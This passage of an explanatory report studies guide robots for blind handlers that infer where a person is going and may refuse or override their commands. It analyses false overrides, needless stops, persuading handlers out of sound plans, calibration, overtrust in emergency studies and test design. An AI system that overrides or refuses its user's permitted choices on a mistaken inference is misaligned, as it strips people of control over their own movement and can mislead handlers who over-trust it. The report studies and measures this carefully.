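Many wrong inferences happen simply because the robot has too little evidence. At the start of a walk, the handler has not yet done anything that distinguishes one plan from another, so the robot guesses. Its objections would then cluster near the start of walks, and the plan it ranks as most likely would change every few metres. It helps if the robot waits, asks the handler, or acts only on what the likely plans have in common.

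Remembering the whole path helps a robot predict which object a person is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa replayed the students' recorded movements through two predictors. One always picked the nearest object. For each object, the other compared the path so far, plus the best way to finish it, with the best path from the start. The second predictor was right for much more of each movement. The test was unfair to the first because the target was never the nearest object, but Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that the second would still have done better if the target had sometimes been the nearest.

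### A goal the robot does not know

A recogniser can assign a high probability to a wrong goal when the right one is missing from its list, as it did with the newly opened pharmacy. The handler would notice the robot making the same mistake on every walk to the same place. Correcting it on one walk would not help on the next unless someone added the goal to the list.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, gave a simulated robot arm a way to detect when the person's task isn't on its list of candidates. The program checks how well the best candidate explains the person's commands. If the fit is good, it blends its help with the commands as usual. If the fit is poor, it gives the person full control. The person can then demonstrate the new task a few times, and the program infers the goal from the demonstrations and adds it to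 the list. The method performed well when the task was on the list, and better than earlier methods when it wasn't.

When a person's actions don't fit the inferred plan, giving back full control makes sense for a robot arm reaching for a cup. For a guide robot on a street, a bad fit could mean that the handler has an errand that isn't among the plans the robot considers, or that the handler is lost and drifting towards the road. In both cases, the robot should probably stop opposing the handler's plan but still refuse steps that are dangerous in themselves.

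Another approach is to avoid inferring goals. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a robot that learns a task from a person who steps in to correct it. The robot has no list of what the person might want and blends the person's movement with its own. A robot like this can't infer the wrong goal, but it also has no basis for telling the handler that the far pavement is blocked on the way to the pharmacy.

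### A wrong model of the person

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot can serve a person better by sometimes disobeying, but their proof requires the robot to have a correct model of the person. They also simulated robots with incorrect models. Some models lacked features that the person cared about, and others included extra, irrelevant features.

The robots with too many features were more obedient than they would have been with the right model, but they still did better than a purely obedient robot and lost nothing in the long run. The robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than if they had followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards the more complex model.

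A robot can disobey an order because its model lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose there are three routes: one short and quiet, one middling in both respects, and one long and noisy. No weighting of length and noise makes the middling route the single best choice, so a robot that models only those two features will refuse to take it, however often the handler asks. The handler may want to pass a friend's house, but the robot cannot represent that reason, so it treats the order as a mistake.

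Milli and colleagues also tried a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it infers. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether acting on them would lead to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If the orders often fail this check, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. A guide robot can't obey ten orders unconditionally at a busy kerb, but it could run the check on harmless choices, such as which side of the street to walk on.

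A mistake about how rational the person is mattered less in these simulations. The robot that used the best-fitting preferences chose the same actions whatever rationality it assumed, because a wrong assumption only scaled all the inferred weights up or down together. A recogniser with a fixed list of goals lacks this protection. In the left-turn example, lowering the assumed rationality, β, left the pharmacy in first place but made its posterior much smaller. This doesn't affect a robot that always helps with the likeliest goal, but it can stop a robot that acts only above a threshold from acting. If β is too high, the robot treats a casual step as strong evidence of a goal. The designer would see this in the records, because plans the robot had rated at 90% would prove correct much less often.

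Errors about beliefs can cause either kind of mistake. If the robot wrongly assumes that the handler has heard about the roadworks, it will expect them to avoid A, so it will say nothing. Shvo and colleagues' simulated observer made this mistake when he assumed Eve knew something she didn't. If the robot wrongly assumes that the handler hasn't heard, it will keep telling them what they already know. When a handler answers "I know" every morning, the robot should store that as evidence about their beliefs.

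### A detour taken for a mistake

People often have a good reason to leave the shortest path, but a recogniser that ranks paths by length can't account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some students moved the arm one joint at a time. This is roundabout by the standard of short, smooth paths, but it was a sensible way to break up a difficult movement. A blind handler may likewise take a longer path along a wall to keep their bearings.

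They also found that a small detour can make the wrong goal seem more likely when two goals lie in a line, like the café and the station. Suppose a handler walking to the café is ten metres from the door and steps three metres aside to get round some tables. This adds about half a metre to the best route to the café, but less than a tenth of a metre to the route to the distant station. With equal priors and β at 1 per metre, the station looks about one and a half times as likely as the café. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a prior that favours the nearer of two such goals. Freedman and Fukunaga's adjustment would do the opposite, because it favours distant goals early in a walk.

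This error should be fairly easy to spot, because the robot objects at the same place on every walk, the handler carries on, and they still arrive. The usual remedy is to learn the costs from the person's own behaviour. Dragan and Srinivasa say this is practical for simple movements and much harder for an arm with many joints. A handful of street routes is a simple case, although the robot would need enough walks on which it didn't interfere.

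### Evidence that the robot made itself

A robot can wrongly treat its own moves as evidence about a person, as PRETCIL did in the letter-block game. Its help can also change how the person acts. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, the students steered less precisely under aggressive help, which made prediction significantly harder. Some students followed the arm's movements without realising that they were no longer in control, which a predictor would count as agreement.

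Suppose the robot gives "pharmacy by B" a probability of 0.6 and steers that way at two successive corners. Handlers who have that plan follow the steering 90% of the time, and handlers with another plan follow it 80% of the time because they assume the robot is avoiding something. Each time the handler complies, the odds should rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, which brings the probability to 0.655 after the second corner. But if the robot uses a model of people walking unaided, in which someone with another plan would make each turn only 30% of the time, the probability reaches 0.931. The robot becomes nearly certain, mostly because it mistakes the effect of its own steering for evidence of the handler's plan.

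A robot with this problem would grow more confident in its inferred plan the more it leads, and the plan would then prove wrong at the destination. The obvious correction is to model how people respond to guidance. Without such a model, the robot can record what the handler did with the handle and ignore where the two of them went.

Robots that learn from corrections need the same care. *BlenDAgger* retrains the robot on a blend of its own action and the person's, rather than on the person's action alone. If the two have equal weight, the robot learns a correction half as large as the one the person made. Repeated corrections would still bring it closer to the right action, but more slowly, so on a street the handler would have to pull it away from the same wrong turning repeatedly.

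### People who learn to steer the robot

People change how they act when they know a machine is interpreting their actions. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, point out that most assistance programs assume they don't. The programs infer a person's goal by comparing their commands with what someone would do without help.

Twenty-four people, mostly students, played a computer game in which the arrow keys moved a spiked ball to pop drifting bubbles. The ball was too fast to control well by hand. Each person played for a minute in each of three conditions. In the first, the keys alone moved the ball. In the second, the program averaged the person's command with its own. In the third, the program moved the ball itself and used the keys only to infer which bubble the person wanted.

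People popped many more bubbles with more assistance, and they pressed the keys less when the program did all the moving. They said they used tricks such as moving along diagonals when they had no help, but with help many steered towards a cluster of bubbles and left the details to the program. Their recorded key presses also differed between the conditions, so the program's assumptions about what the commands meant no longer held.

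In a second study, members of the public used a robot arm to pick up a cup while the arm's assistance pulled it towards the wrong places. They still managed to pick up the cup by correcting for the pull. This is an encouraging sign that people can cope with a robot that has the wrong goal, but these participants could see the cup, and a missed grasp did no harm.

A handler could adapt in ways that hide the robot's mistakes. If the robot always hesitates near A, the handler may learn to say "forward" early and firmly, or to name the café just to get past without delay. The robot then records this as a firm wish to go to the café. If the manufacturer later fixes the hesitation, the handler's habit causes the opposite error. One sign of this adaptation would be a recogniser that works well with new handlers but gets worse with experienced ones.

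Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) tried to include this adaptation in the robot's model. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the robot models how willing a person is to adapt, so that it can guide them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, without losing their trust. This is close to an override, and it works only if the robot is right about which strategy is better. Aronson and Short propose making the robot's prediction visible, so that people can tell what they are correcting. For a blind handler, the robot would have to speak its prediction or signal it through the handle.

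### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

If harmful plans are rare, even an accurate recogniser will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose that 1 crossing plan in 1,000 would end in harm, and that the robot flags 95% of the harmful plans and 2% of the rest. In 1,000 crossings it flags an average of 0.95 harmful plans and about 20 harmless ones (0.02 × 999), so about 4.5% of its flags are correct.

The table below gives the total loss per 1,000 crossings, with a loss of 100 for each missed harmful plan and 5 for each false override. The last row assumes that the robot asks or warns, at a loss of 1 each time, and that the handler then always makes the right choice.

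| Response to a flag | Harm not prevented | Loss from responding | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Override | 5 | 99.9 | 104.9 |
| Ask or warn | 5 | 20.9 | 25.9 |

Overriding on every flag does slightly more harm than having no robot. This is consistent with the threshold rule, which for these losses permits an override only when the plan is at least 4.8% likely to be harmful. A robot that correctly calculated the probability as 4.5% would leave the handler alone. But if it assumed beforehand that harmful and sound plans were equally likely, it would calculate 98% from the same flag and override.

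A slight change in the assumptions would turn the small net loss into a gain. For example, overriding would produce a net gain if the robot wrongly flagged 1.8% of sound plans instead of 2%. The gain would be much larger if the loss from an accident were set at 1,000, which is not too high for a death. In all these cases, though, the handler would still get about 20 needless stops for each justified one. Someone who crosses ten roads a day would be stopped wrongly every five days and correctly about every three and a half months.

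A second check before overriding would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. If it also caught 95% of harmful plans and let through only a tenth of the false flags, about 31% of the remaining overrides would be correct. But both checks would probably rely on the same map, and often on the same guess about the plan, so they would tend to fail in the same cases.

### Whether the person will notice

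The last row of the table depends on the handler correcting the robot when it is wrong. Experiments on emergencies give reason to doubt that the handler will do so.

The classic study is Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot. In further trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in. Some participants followed the robot even after researchers told them it had broken down, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

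This surprised the researchers, because people in their earlier virtual studies had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to another person or, in this case, a robot.

A later study, led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, used more convincing virtual reality. Nearly three in five people followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes, as the Turlock Journal reported in *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). A Korean news report, Insight's *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026), describes the experiment. About 300 students explored a detailed virtual copy of the real laboratory. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell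 of smoke and a heater supplied warmth. In the shooting scenario, students heard screams and breaking glass. After going the wrong way twice, the robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it.

With a robot guiding them, 59% of participants walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the fire or the gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that didn't look human. When the robot shut down and stopped guiding them, every participant went straight to safety or hid.

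That last result matters because people can follow a robot for several reasons. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* uses the share of people who follow a robot to measure both its usefulness and their trust in it. Someone who doesn't know where the exit is might follow a robot they don't trust much. But these students could find safety as soon as the robot was gone, so not knowing the way doesn't explain why they had followed it.

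How far a virtual result applies to a real building is less certain. In a pre-registered comparison, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were much the same in virtual and real settings. However, interviews in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) suggest that people working with virtual robots judged them more by results, and relied on them differently, than people working with real ones. The 59% figure is therefore evidence that the problem is common, but weaker evidence of how common it would be on a street.

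Two other studies from the same university come closer to an override. In one, over half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory, is also studying whether people feel they are no longer responsible once the robot is "in charge". In the other, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people controlled a simulated armed drone and identified targets with a robot's advice. About two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. The robot's advice was random, and participants had been told it could be wrong.

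None of these people had a visual impairment or had trained with the robot. A visually impaired handler who walks with the same robot every day might learn how it behaves and resist more, but they also have less independent information about the street, which could make them resist less. In interviews for *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions that appear as figures in the user's surroundings, one person said of a wrong direction, "I might follow without questioning it", and another worried about being led towards traffic.

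Whether the handler notices also depends on what the robot got wrong. If it leads them to the café instead of the pharmacy, they find out when they arrive. If it stops them for a car that doesn't exist, they stand safely at the kerb for a few seconds and have no reason to think anything went wrong. The students with the robot arm could see it miss the target, which may be why they resisted and the people in the burning building didn't.

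Overreliance weakens the case for asking and warning. Suppose the handler always heeds a correct warning but also accepts the robot's detour after 59% of false flags (a figure borrowed purely for illustration). The total loss per 1,000 crossings then rises from 25.9 to about 85, which is still less than the 100 for doing nothing, but most of the advantage over an outright override is lost. The wording therefore matters. "The far pavement is blocked, if you're crossing here" lets the handler judge whether the warning applies, while "Let's go to B" invites them to follow.

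### Trust lost by being right

A correct override can also damage trust. Mirsky warns that this may happen whenever an override goes against a person's intuition, even if the outcome is good. On a street, overrides will often go against the handler's intuition, because the robot is most useful when it has detected something the handler hasn't. If the robot holds a handler back from a silent electric car, the handler feels a tug but hears nothing. Because no accident follows, the handler can't tell this stop from the 20 needless ones.

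A handler who correctly concludes that most of the robot's objections are mistaken may start to push through all of them. The robot can help by giving its reason at once, even when it seems obvious ("car from the left"), and by admitting when it was wrong. Mirsky cites work by Vered and colleagues in which people trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for explanations as needed than when it gave them in a fixed sequence. At the kerb, the robot might give a word or two straight away and the rest only if the handler asks.

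A friendly manner may not protect the robot from distrust. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* summarizes the result by saying the more engaging robot had the most to lose. The researchers tracked brain activity and hormones as well as what people said and did.

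This seems to conflict with the virtual fire study, where people were more likely to follow the humanoid even after its errors. The difference may be that one study involved a conversation and the other an emergency, in which stress narrows attention. If so, a handler could ignore the robot on quiet streets because of its past mistakes, but follow it without question when something frightening happens.

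### Who is accountable

Mirsky expects responsibility to become harder to assign as robots gain discretion to override people, and cites Rachum-Twaig and Somech's argument that the law can't simply reuse rules made for human agents. The source of an error at least suggests who may be responsible. If the pharmacy was missing from the list, whoever maintains the map may be at fault. The recogniser's designers are at fault if the robot was 93% sure because it had counted its own steering as evidence.

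The handler's share of the liability is harder to settle. Slavkovik and colleagues' rule, that people who overrule a refusal accept liability, is reasonable for a handler who has heard the reason and decides to cross. It doesn't cover a handler who goes along with a false override and gets hurt on the detour. The handler could in principle have objected, but if more than half of sighted students will follow a robot towards a fire, it would be unfair to treat a blind handler's silence as consent.

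To assign responsibility, an investigator would need to know which plan the robot had inferred, how probable it was, what the robot told the handler, how old its information was, and which movements were the handler's own. The robot should record this for every override, including those that nobody complains about. While a missed override can lead to an injury and an accident report, a false one may only make someone miss a train, and without a record neither that person nor the manufacturer can tell that the robot was wrong.

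## Testing a robot before it may override people

Researchers usually test a recogniser by checking whether it identifies the right goal. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026), for example, reports how often the program was right, how many goals it named, what share of those were correct, how often it called a planner and how long it took. These scores don't measure whether a robot would stop the right handler at the right crossing. Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies the pharmacy as the goal on 95% of walks and picks the right crossing on 80% of those. It has the whole plan right on only 76% of walks. On another 19%, it has the right goal but the wrong crossing, and the goal score still counts those walks as successes.

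Even the goal score depends on how testers treat ties. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) counts a goal as recognised only if no other goal has the same top score. In the earlier results for the landmark method, a goal tied for the top score also counted. The stricter count suits a robot that may override people, because a tie between the café and the pharmacy gives it no basis for warning about the crossing.

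Mirsky and Stone suggested what to measure at each of their five stages. A robot that may override people needs some further measures.

| Stage | Mirsky and Stone's measures | Also needed for an override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global objectives | Accuracy, precision, efficiency | How often the robot misjudges a hazard |
| Local objectives | The same, plus the handler's impressions | How early the right goal settles |
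| Plan recognition | Recognising plans in new places, telling rival plans apart | Whether the probabilities are right |
| Consistency check | Timely detection, share of conflicts resolved without disobedience | False and missed overrides |
| Mediation | Safe, efficient and explainable disobedience | Time left to act |

Recognisers have been difficult to compare on whole plans. Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries*, noted that plan recognisers had no standard format and that nobody had compared them on a common testbed. They proposed a format for plan libraries and a set of criteria for comparing recognisers.

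### Timing

*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) measures how often the right goal ranks first as the observations come in. In its worked example, the right goal ranks first after the fourth of ten observations, drops out of first place after the fifth, and ranks first again from the sixth onwards, for a score of 60%. A robot that acted after the fifth observation would have acted on the wrong goal.

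*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) also measures convergence, the point from which the correct goal stays ranked first. On its harder problems, where the goals were close together, the best method converged with 23% of the observations left. On the 110-metre walk to the pharmacy over crossing A, that would be about 25 metres from the door, after the handler has crossed.

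The useful figure for an override is the time between when the recogniser settles on the right plan and the last moment the robot can act. If it settles when the handler is 10 metres from A and walking at 1.2 metres a second, the handler reaches the kerb about eight seconds later, which is enough time for a five-second question and answer. A recogniser that takes 16 seconds to compute, as GPT-5.4 did, would answer when the handler was nearly across the road.

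### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if the plans it gives a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and the same holds for other probabilities. The threshold rule depends on calibration. With the roadworks beyond A, the robot should override when the probability is above 0.556. If the recogniser gives 0.9 to plans that are right only half the time, the robot will override at an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 2 for doing nothing. Checking calibration takes many walks. Out of 100 plans that it gives 0.9, a calibrated recogniser will usually be right about 84 to 96 times, so 100 cases aren't enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.85.

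*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. It recommends proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by giving the true probability. One example is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

Suppose half of the handlers at a corner cross at A. A recogniser that always gives this a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for predicting which handlers will cross there, and its average penalty is 0.25. Another recogniser gives 0.8 or 0.2 and favours the correct outcome 90% of the time. It is underconfident, but its average penalty is only 0.10. Correcting its probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the penalty to 0.09, and this reduction of 0.01 is its calibration loss.

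Even a small calibration loss can change whether a robot overrides a person. With a threshold of 0.85, a robot using the uncorrected recogniser would never act. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* also points out that a common calibration measure checks only the highest probability in each forecast. Lower probabilities can also affect the decision to override. When a car was coming, a probability of 0.16 for the plan to cross at A was enough to justify an override. A brief literature search found no published calibration results for plan recognisers.

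### False overrides and conflicts settled by talking

Testers need to measure both the share of sound plans that the robot overrides and the share of its overrides that are wrong. The first can be low while the second is very high, because harmful plans are rare. For both measures, testers should count an override as wrong if the robot was right about the street but the handler never had the plan it inferred.

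Mirsky and Stone's metric, the share of conflicts resolved without disobedience, rewards a robot for asking or explaining before it refuses. But a robot can also score well by persuading people to abandon good plans. Suppose it detects 100 conflicts and 70 end after a warning. If the handler gave up a sound plan in 20 of those 70, only 50 were successes, and the other 20 had much the same effect as a false override. Testers would have to compare the outcome with the handler's original intention and ask the handler afterwards whether the change was an improvement.

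### Datasets with one way to reach each goal

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard datasets for testing recognisers don't include different observation sequences for the same goal. The sequences also come from one family of planners, which decide what to explore next using a rough estimate of how far away the goal is. A recogniser may therefore do well because it suits the plans that these planners tend to produce. This would be like testing a robot only on handlers who reach the pharmacy over crossing A.

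Abdelwahed and colleagues instead used a top-k planner, which returns several plans for the same goal, to generate five plans for each problem in Ramírez and Geffner's dataset. They then hid some of the actions at random. Their Version Coverage Score is the share of these versions in which the recogniser finds the right goal. They call a recogniser resilient on a goal if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In a block-stacking example with half of the actions visible, the recogniser found the right goal in one of five versions, for a score of 0.2.

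The test used one recogniser, the landmark method. The table shows its precision, which is the percentage of the goals it named that were right. A goal counts as recognised only if the method succeeds on a minimum number of the five versions.

| Actions seen | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 70 | 61 | 49 | 35 |
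| 50% | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 93 | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

Which plan the person follows hardly affects the recogniser's accuracy when every action is visible, but it matters a great deal when only a tenth are, which is about as much evidence as an early warning has to rely on. Abdelwahed and colleagues also report 81% at that level for a threshold of zero, but by their definition a goal then passes even if the recogniser gets all five versions wrong.

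The accuracy figures look much better, at 76% for all five versions with a tenth of the actions visible, because accuracy is the share of all candidate goals labelled correctly. With 15 candidates, a recogniser that names a single wrong goal mislabels only that goal and the true one. It labels the other 13 correctly and scores 87%.

The evidence for planner bias is weaker. With a tenth of the actions visible, accuracy was 85% on the old dataset and between 76% and 89% on the new one, depending on the threshold. Any fallible recogniser will score lower if it has to be right five times instead of once. To isolate the bias, testers could compare average single-sequence scores on the old and new datasets.

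A high Version Coverage Score wouldn't be enough to justify an override. It shows that the recogniser can identify the pharmacy as the goal whichever crossing the handler uses, but not that it can identify the crossing. The new plans also all work, so the dataset contains no mistaken plans.

### From recordings to supervised walks

A developer could test the robot in four steps, and give it more power to affect the handler at each one.

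1. **Recorded behaviour.** Handlers tell a researcher their destination and route, then walk with their usual cane, dog or human guide. The recogniser later processes the recording without access to the stated plan. The developer stops the recording at each corner and kerb to check what the robot would have done. The test should use handlers and neighbourhoods that played no part in building the recogniser.
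2. **Simulation with mistaken people.** Some simulated handlers believe that A has a signal, some forget that the pharmacy closes for lunch, some drift off the pavement, and some knowingly accept a risk. The developer knows each one's plan and can count every false and missed override. The simulated people shouldn't follow the same model of error that the recogniser assumes, as they did in some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests. In some runs, the handler should be right and the robot's map wrong.
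3. **Recommendations without control.** The robot walks with real handlers and can recommend an override but can't carry it out. A human guide walks alongside to keep the handler safe.
4. **Supervised use.** The robot can decline or block, and a trainer beside the handler can release them at once.

The intelligent disobedience game that Hornig and Mirsky devised could serve as a first simulation if the developer added cars that come and go.

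In the third step, the robot's advice affects the result. If it recommends B and the handler goes there, nobody can observe whether the handler would have crossed at A. The researcher therefore needs the handler's plan in advance, as with the recordings. The robot should also withhold a randomly chosen half of its recommendations and only log them. The researcher can then see what handlers do without advice and how often they follow bad advice when the robot gives it.

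The closest published model for supervised use is the robot test in *GuideNav* (Hwang, Giudice and colleagues, 2025). The robot repeats a route that a person has taught it by remote control. Three experienced guide-dog handlers walked familiar routes with it. A blindfolded guide-dog trainer then walked a standard guide-dog evaluation route with it while another trainer assessed them. Across a total of 4.9 kilometres, the robot made all 46 turns, had one collision and needed six interventions.

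In Hwang and colleagues' study, the robot received a single command to start and followed the taught route to the end, so it had no plan to infer, and the study didn't count refusals. The same arrangement would work for a robot that refuses, with a professional judging each refusal as it happens. The test would need many more people, since reactions varied widely. On a 100-point usability scale, two handlers gave the robot 92.5 and 95, while the third gave it 32.5 and later 40. The blindfolded trainer gave it 52.5, compared with 80 for a guide dog.

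### How many walks are enough

Suppose the robot makes a false override on a share r of sound plans. The probability that it makes none in n independent plans is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Sound plans with no false override | Upper bound on the rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
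| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a false override rate of 0.1% would mean one false override every 100 days, on average, for someone who crosses ten roads a day. If the robot makes one false override during the test, the test must cover about 4,740 plans in total to establish that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

The calculation optimistically treats each plan as independent. Thirty handlers could produce 3,000 plans in ten days by making ten crossings a day each. But if the robot's errors come from a missing shop or a misjudged habit, they will affect the same handler every day. In the worst case, the test amounts to 30 independent results, and up to 9.5% of handlers could have a persistent, undetected problem. A test with more handlers and fewer walks each would be more informative.

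Missed overrides are harder to measure. To show that the robot catches at least 95% of harmful plans, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. If one crossing plan in 1,000 is harmful, observing 59 harmful plans would take about 59,000 ordinary crossings, or 16 years of walking for one person. The catch rate therefore has to be estimated mostly from simulation and staged hazards, and the estimate's reliability depends on how closely they resemble real streets.

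The bound also applies only to the version of the recogniser that made the decisions, so the count starts again if the developer changes it. Even a small update to the list of destinations can matter. In the left-turn example, leaving out the pharmacy was enough to push the café past a 90% threshold. The developer can shorten the repeat test by running the new version on the recordings and on the walks where the robot stayed silent. Walks where the robot spoke are less useful because the handler was reacting to the old version.

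### Guide robots in use in 2026

Several guide robots are already on the streets, mainly in China. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Suzhou has dozens of four-legged robots called Xiaosu that people can book through an app. Xiaosu warns its user about obstacles and tells them to wait at red lights. In Chengdu, blind volunteers have tested Xiaowen, which stops at traffic lights and brakes when an electric bike darts out, according to *“赛博导盲犬”上岗，视障人士出行更顺畅* (2026) in 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily). Neither report gives error rates.

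The maker of Xiaoyuan, a guide robot with both wheels and legs, reports obstacle avoidance rates of at least 99% indoors and at least 96% outdoors (Shen and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate*). Field tests are under way on roads and in parks and shopping areas in Hangzhou. The article doesn't explain what counts as an obstacle or a failure. If the outdoor figure means a 96% chance of avoiding each obstacle, and failures are independent, the robot has a 64% chance of failing at least once on a walk past 25 obstacles.

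These rates can't show how well a robot would handle an override. A robot that refused every command to move would avoid all obstacles, so a robot can score high and still make many needless stops. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot has understood where the handler is going.

Research prototypes have gone through much smaller tests. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* reports three runs over a curved bridge and three round a bin and a planter. It sensibly counts the handler's collisions separately from the robot's. The handler never hit anything with Milo, whereas a simpler control program led them into the bin or over the edge of the path every time. But six runs without a handler collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 39%. Milo also can't cross streets, so the tests couldn't cover refusing to cross.

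Other projects have left refusing commands for later. *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (2023) lists rejecting unsafe commands as future work. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which describes work with a guide-dog handler to adapt Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, calls intelligent disobedience a critical safety skill but lists it only as "possible" for Spot.

In December 2026, a short search of news, the web and research papers found no figures on how often any guide robot refuses commands or how often its refusals are wrong. The search didn't cover standards bodies, regulators or guide-dog organisations, which may have such figures.

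### What handlers and trainers want from a refusal

The same search found no study in which a robot refused a blind person's plan and researchers asked the person about the refusal. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* asked 18 people about topics such as the robot's gait, navigation and controls. The best evidence about refusals comes from people's experience with dogs. For *Towards Robotic Companions*, Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 guide-dog handlers and five trainers.

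Handlers want to know why their guide has stopped. One said of guide dogs, "They can't communicate why, but they just stop." The handler then has to feel for the danger with a foot or hand. Some go ahead when they find nothing, which has led to falls. Most of those interviewed wanted more information about their surroundings. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) present a dialogue system they built that lets a guide robot describe its plans and the scene aloud, so that it and the handler can decide together.

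A spoken reason should also convey doubt. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, had six blind people use a robot in a museum over three weeks. When the robot stopped for an obstacle, a language model used a camera image to explain why in one sentence. The researchers prompted the model not to use phrases such as "I do not know" and "I cannot judge". That keeps messages short, but a handler deciding whether to overrule a refusal needs to know when the robot is unsure. The participants increasingly let the robot ask people to move when the museum was noisy or crowded, and did it themselves when it was quiet. How much control people want may therefore depend on the setting and change with practice, which a single trial would miss.

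The blindfolded trainer in the *GuideNav* test said that a handler can feel through the harness that a dog is slowing as it approaches a curve, while the robot gave fewer such cues. When there is time, a robot that slows gradually before refusing would shock the person less than one that stops suddenly.

Handlers also want to correct wrong guesses about where they are going. Two handlers in *Towards Robotic Companions* had dogs that turned in at a familiar grocery shop when the handler was heading somewhere else, and each had to say a firm "No". A trainer explained that handlers often don't train this out of the dog, because "some days you want the dog to go there". A robot should likewise apply such a correction to that day's walk, without treating the shop as a less likely destination on every later walk.

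Several handlers insisted on keeping authority over a robot, and two subway stories show why it is difficult to test whether they should. One handler, who grew up in New York, sometimes urges her dog along a narrow part of the platform that it treats as unsafe. Guide-dog schools teach people never to do this, but she knows the station and has judged that she can pass. A trainer described another handler who heard a train, was sure it was hers and told her dog to board. The train wasn't there, and she fell and died. A test of whether the robot or the handler should make the final decision needs to include both kinds of handler, who will sound equally certain when they repeat the command.
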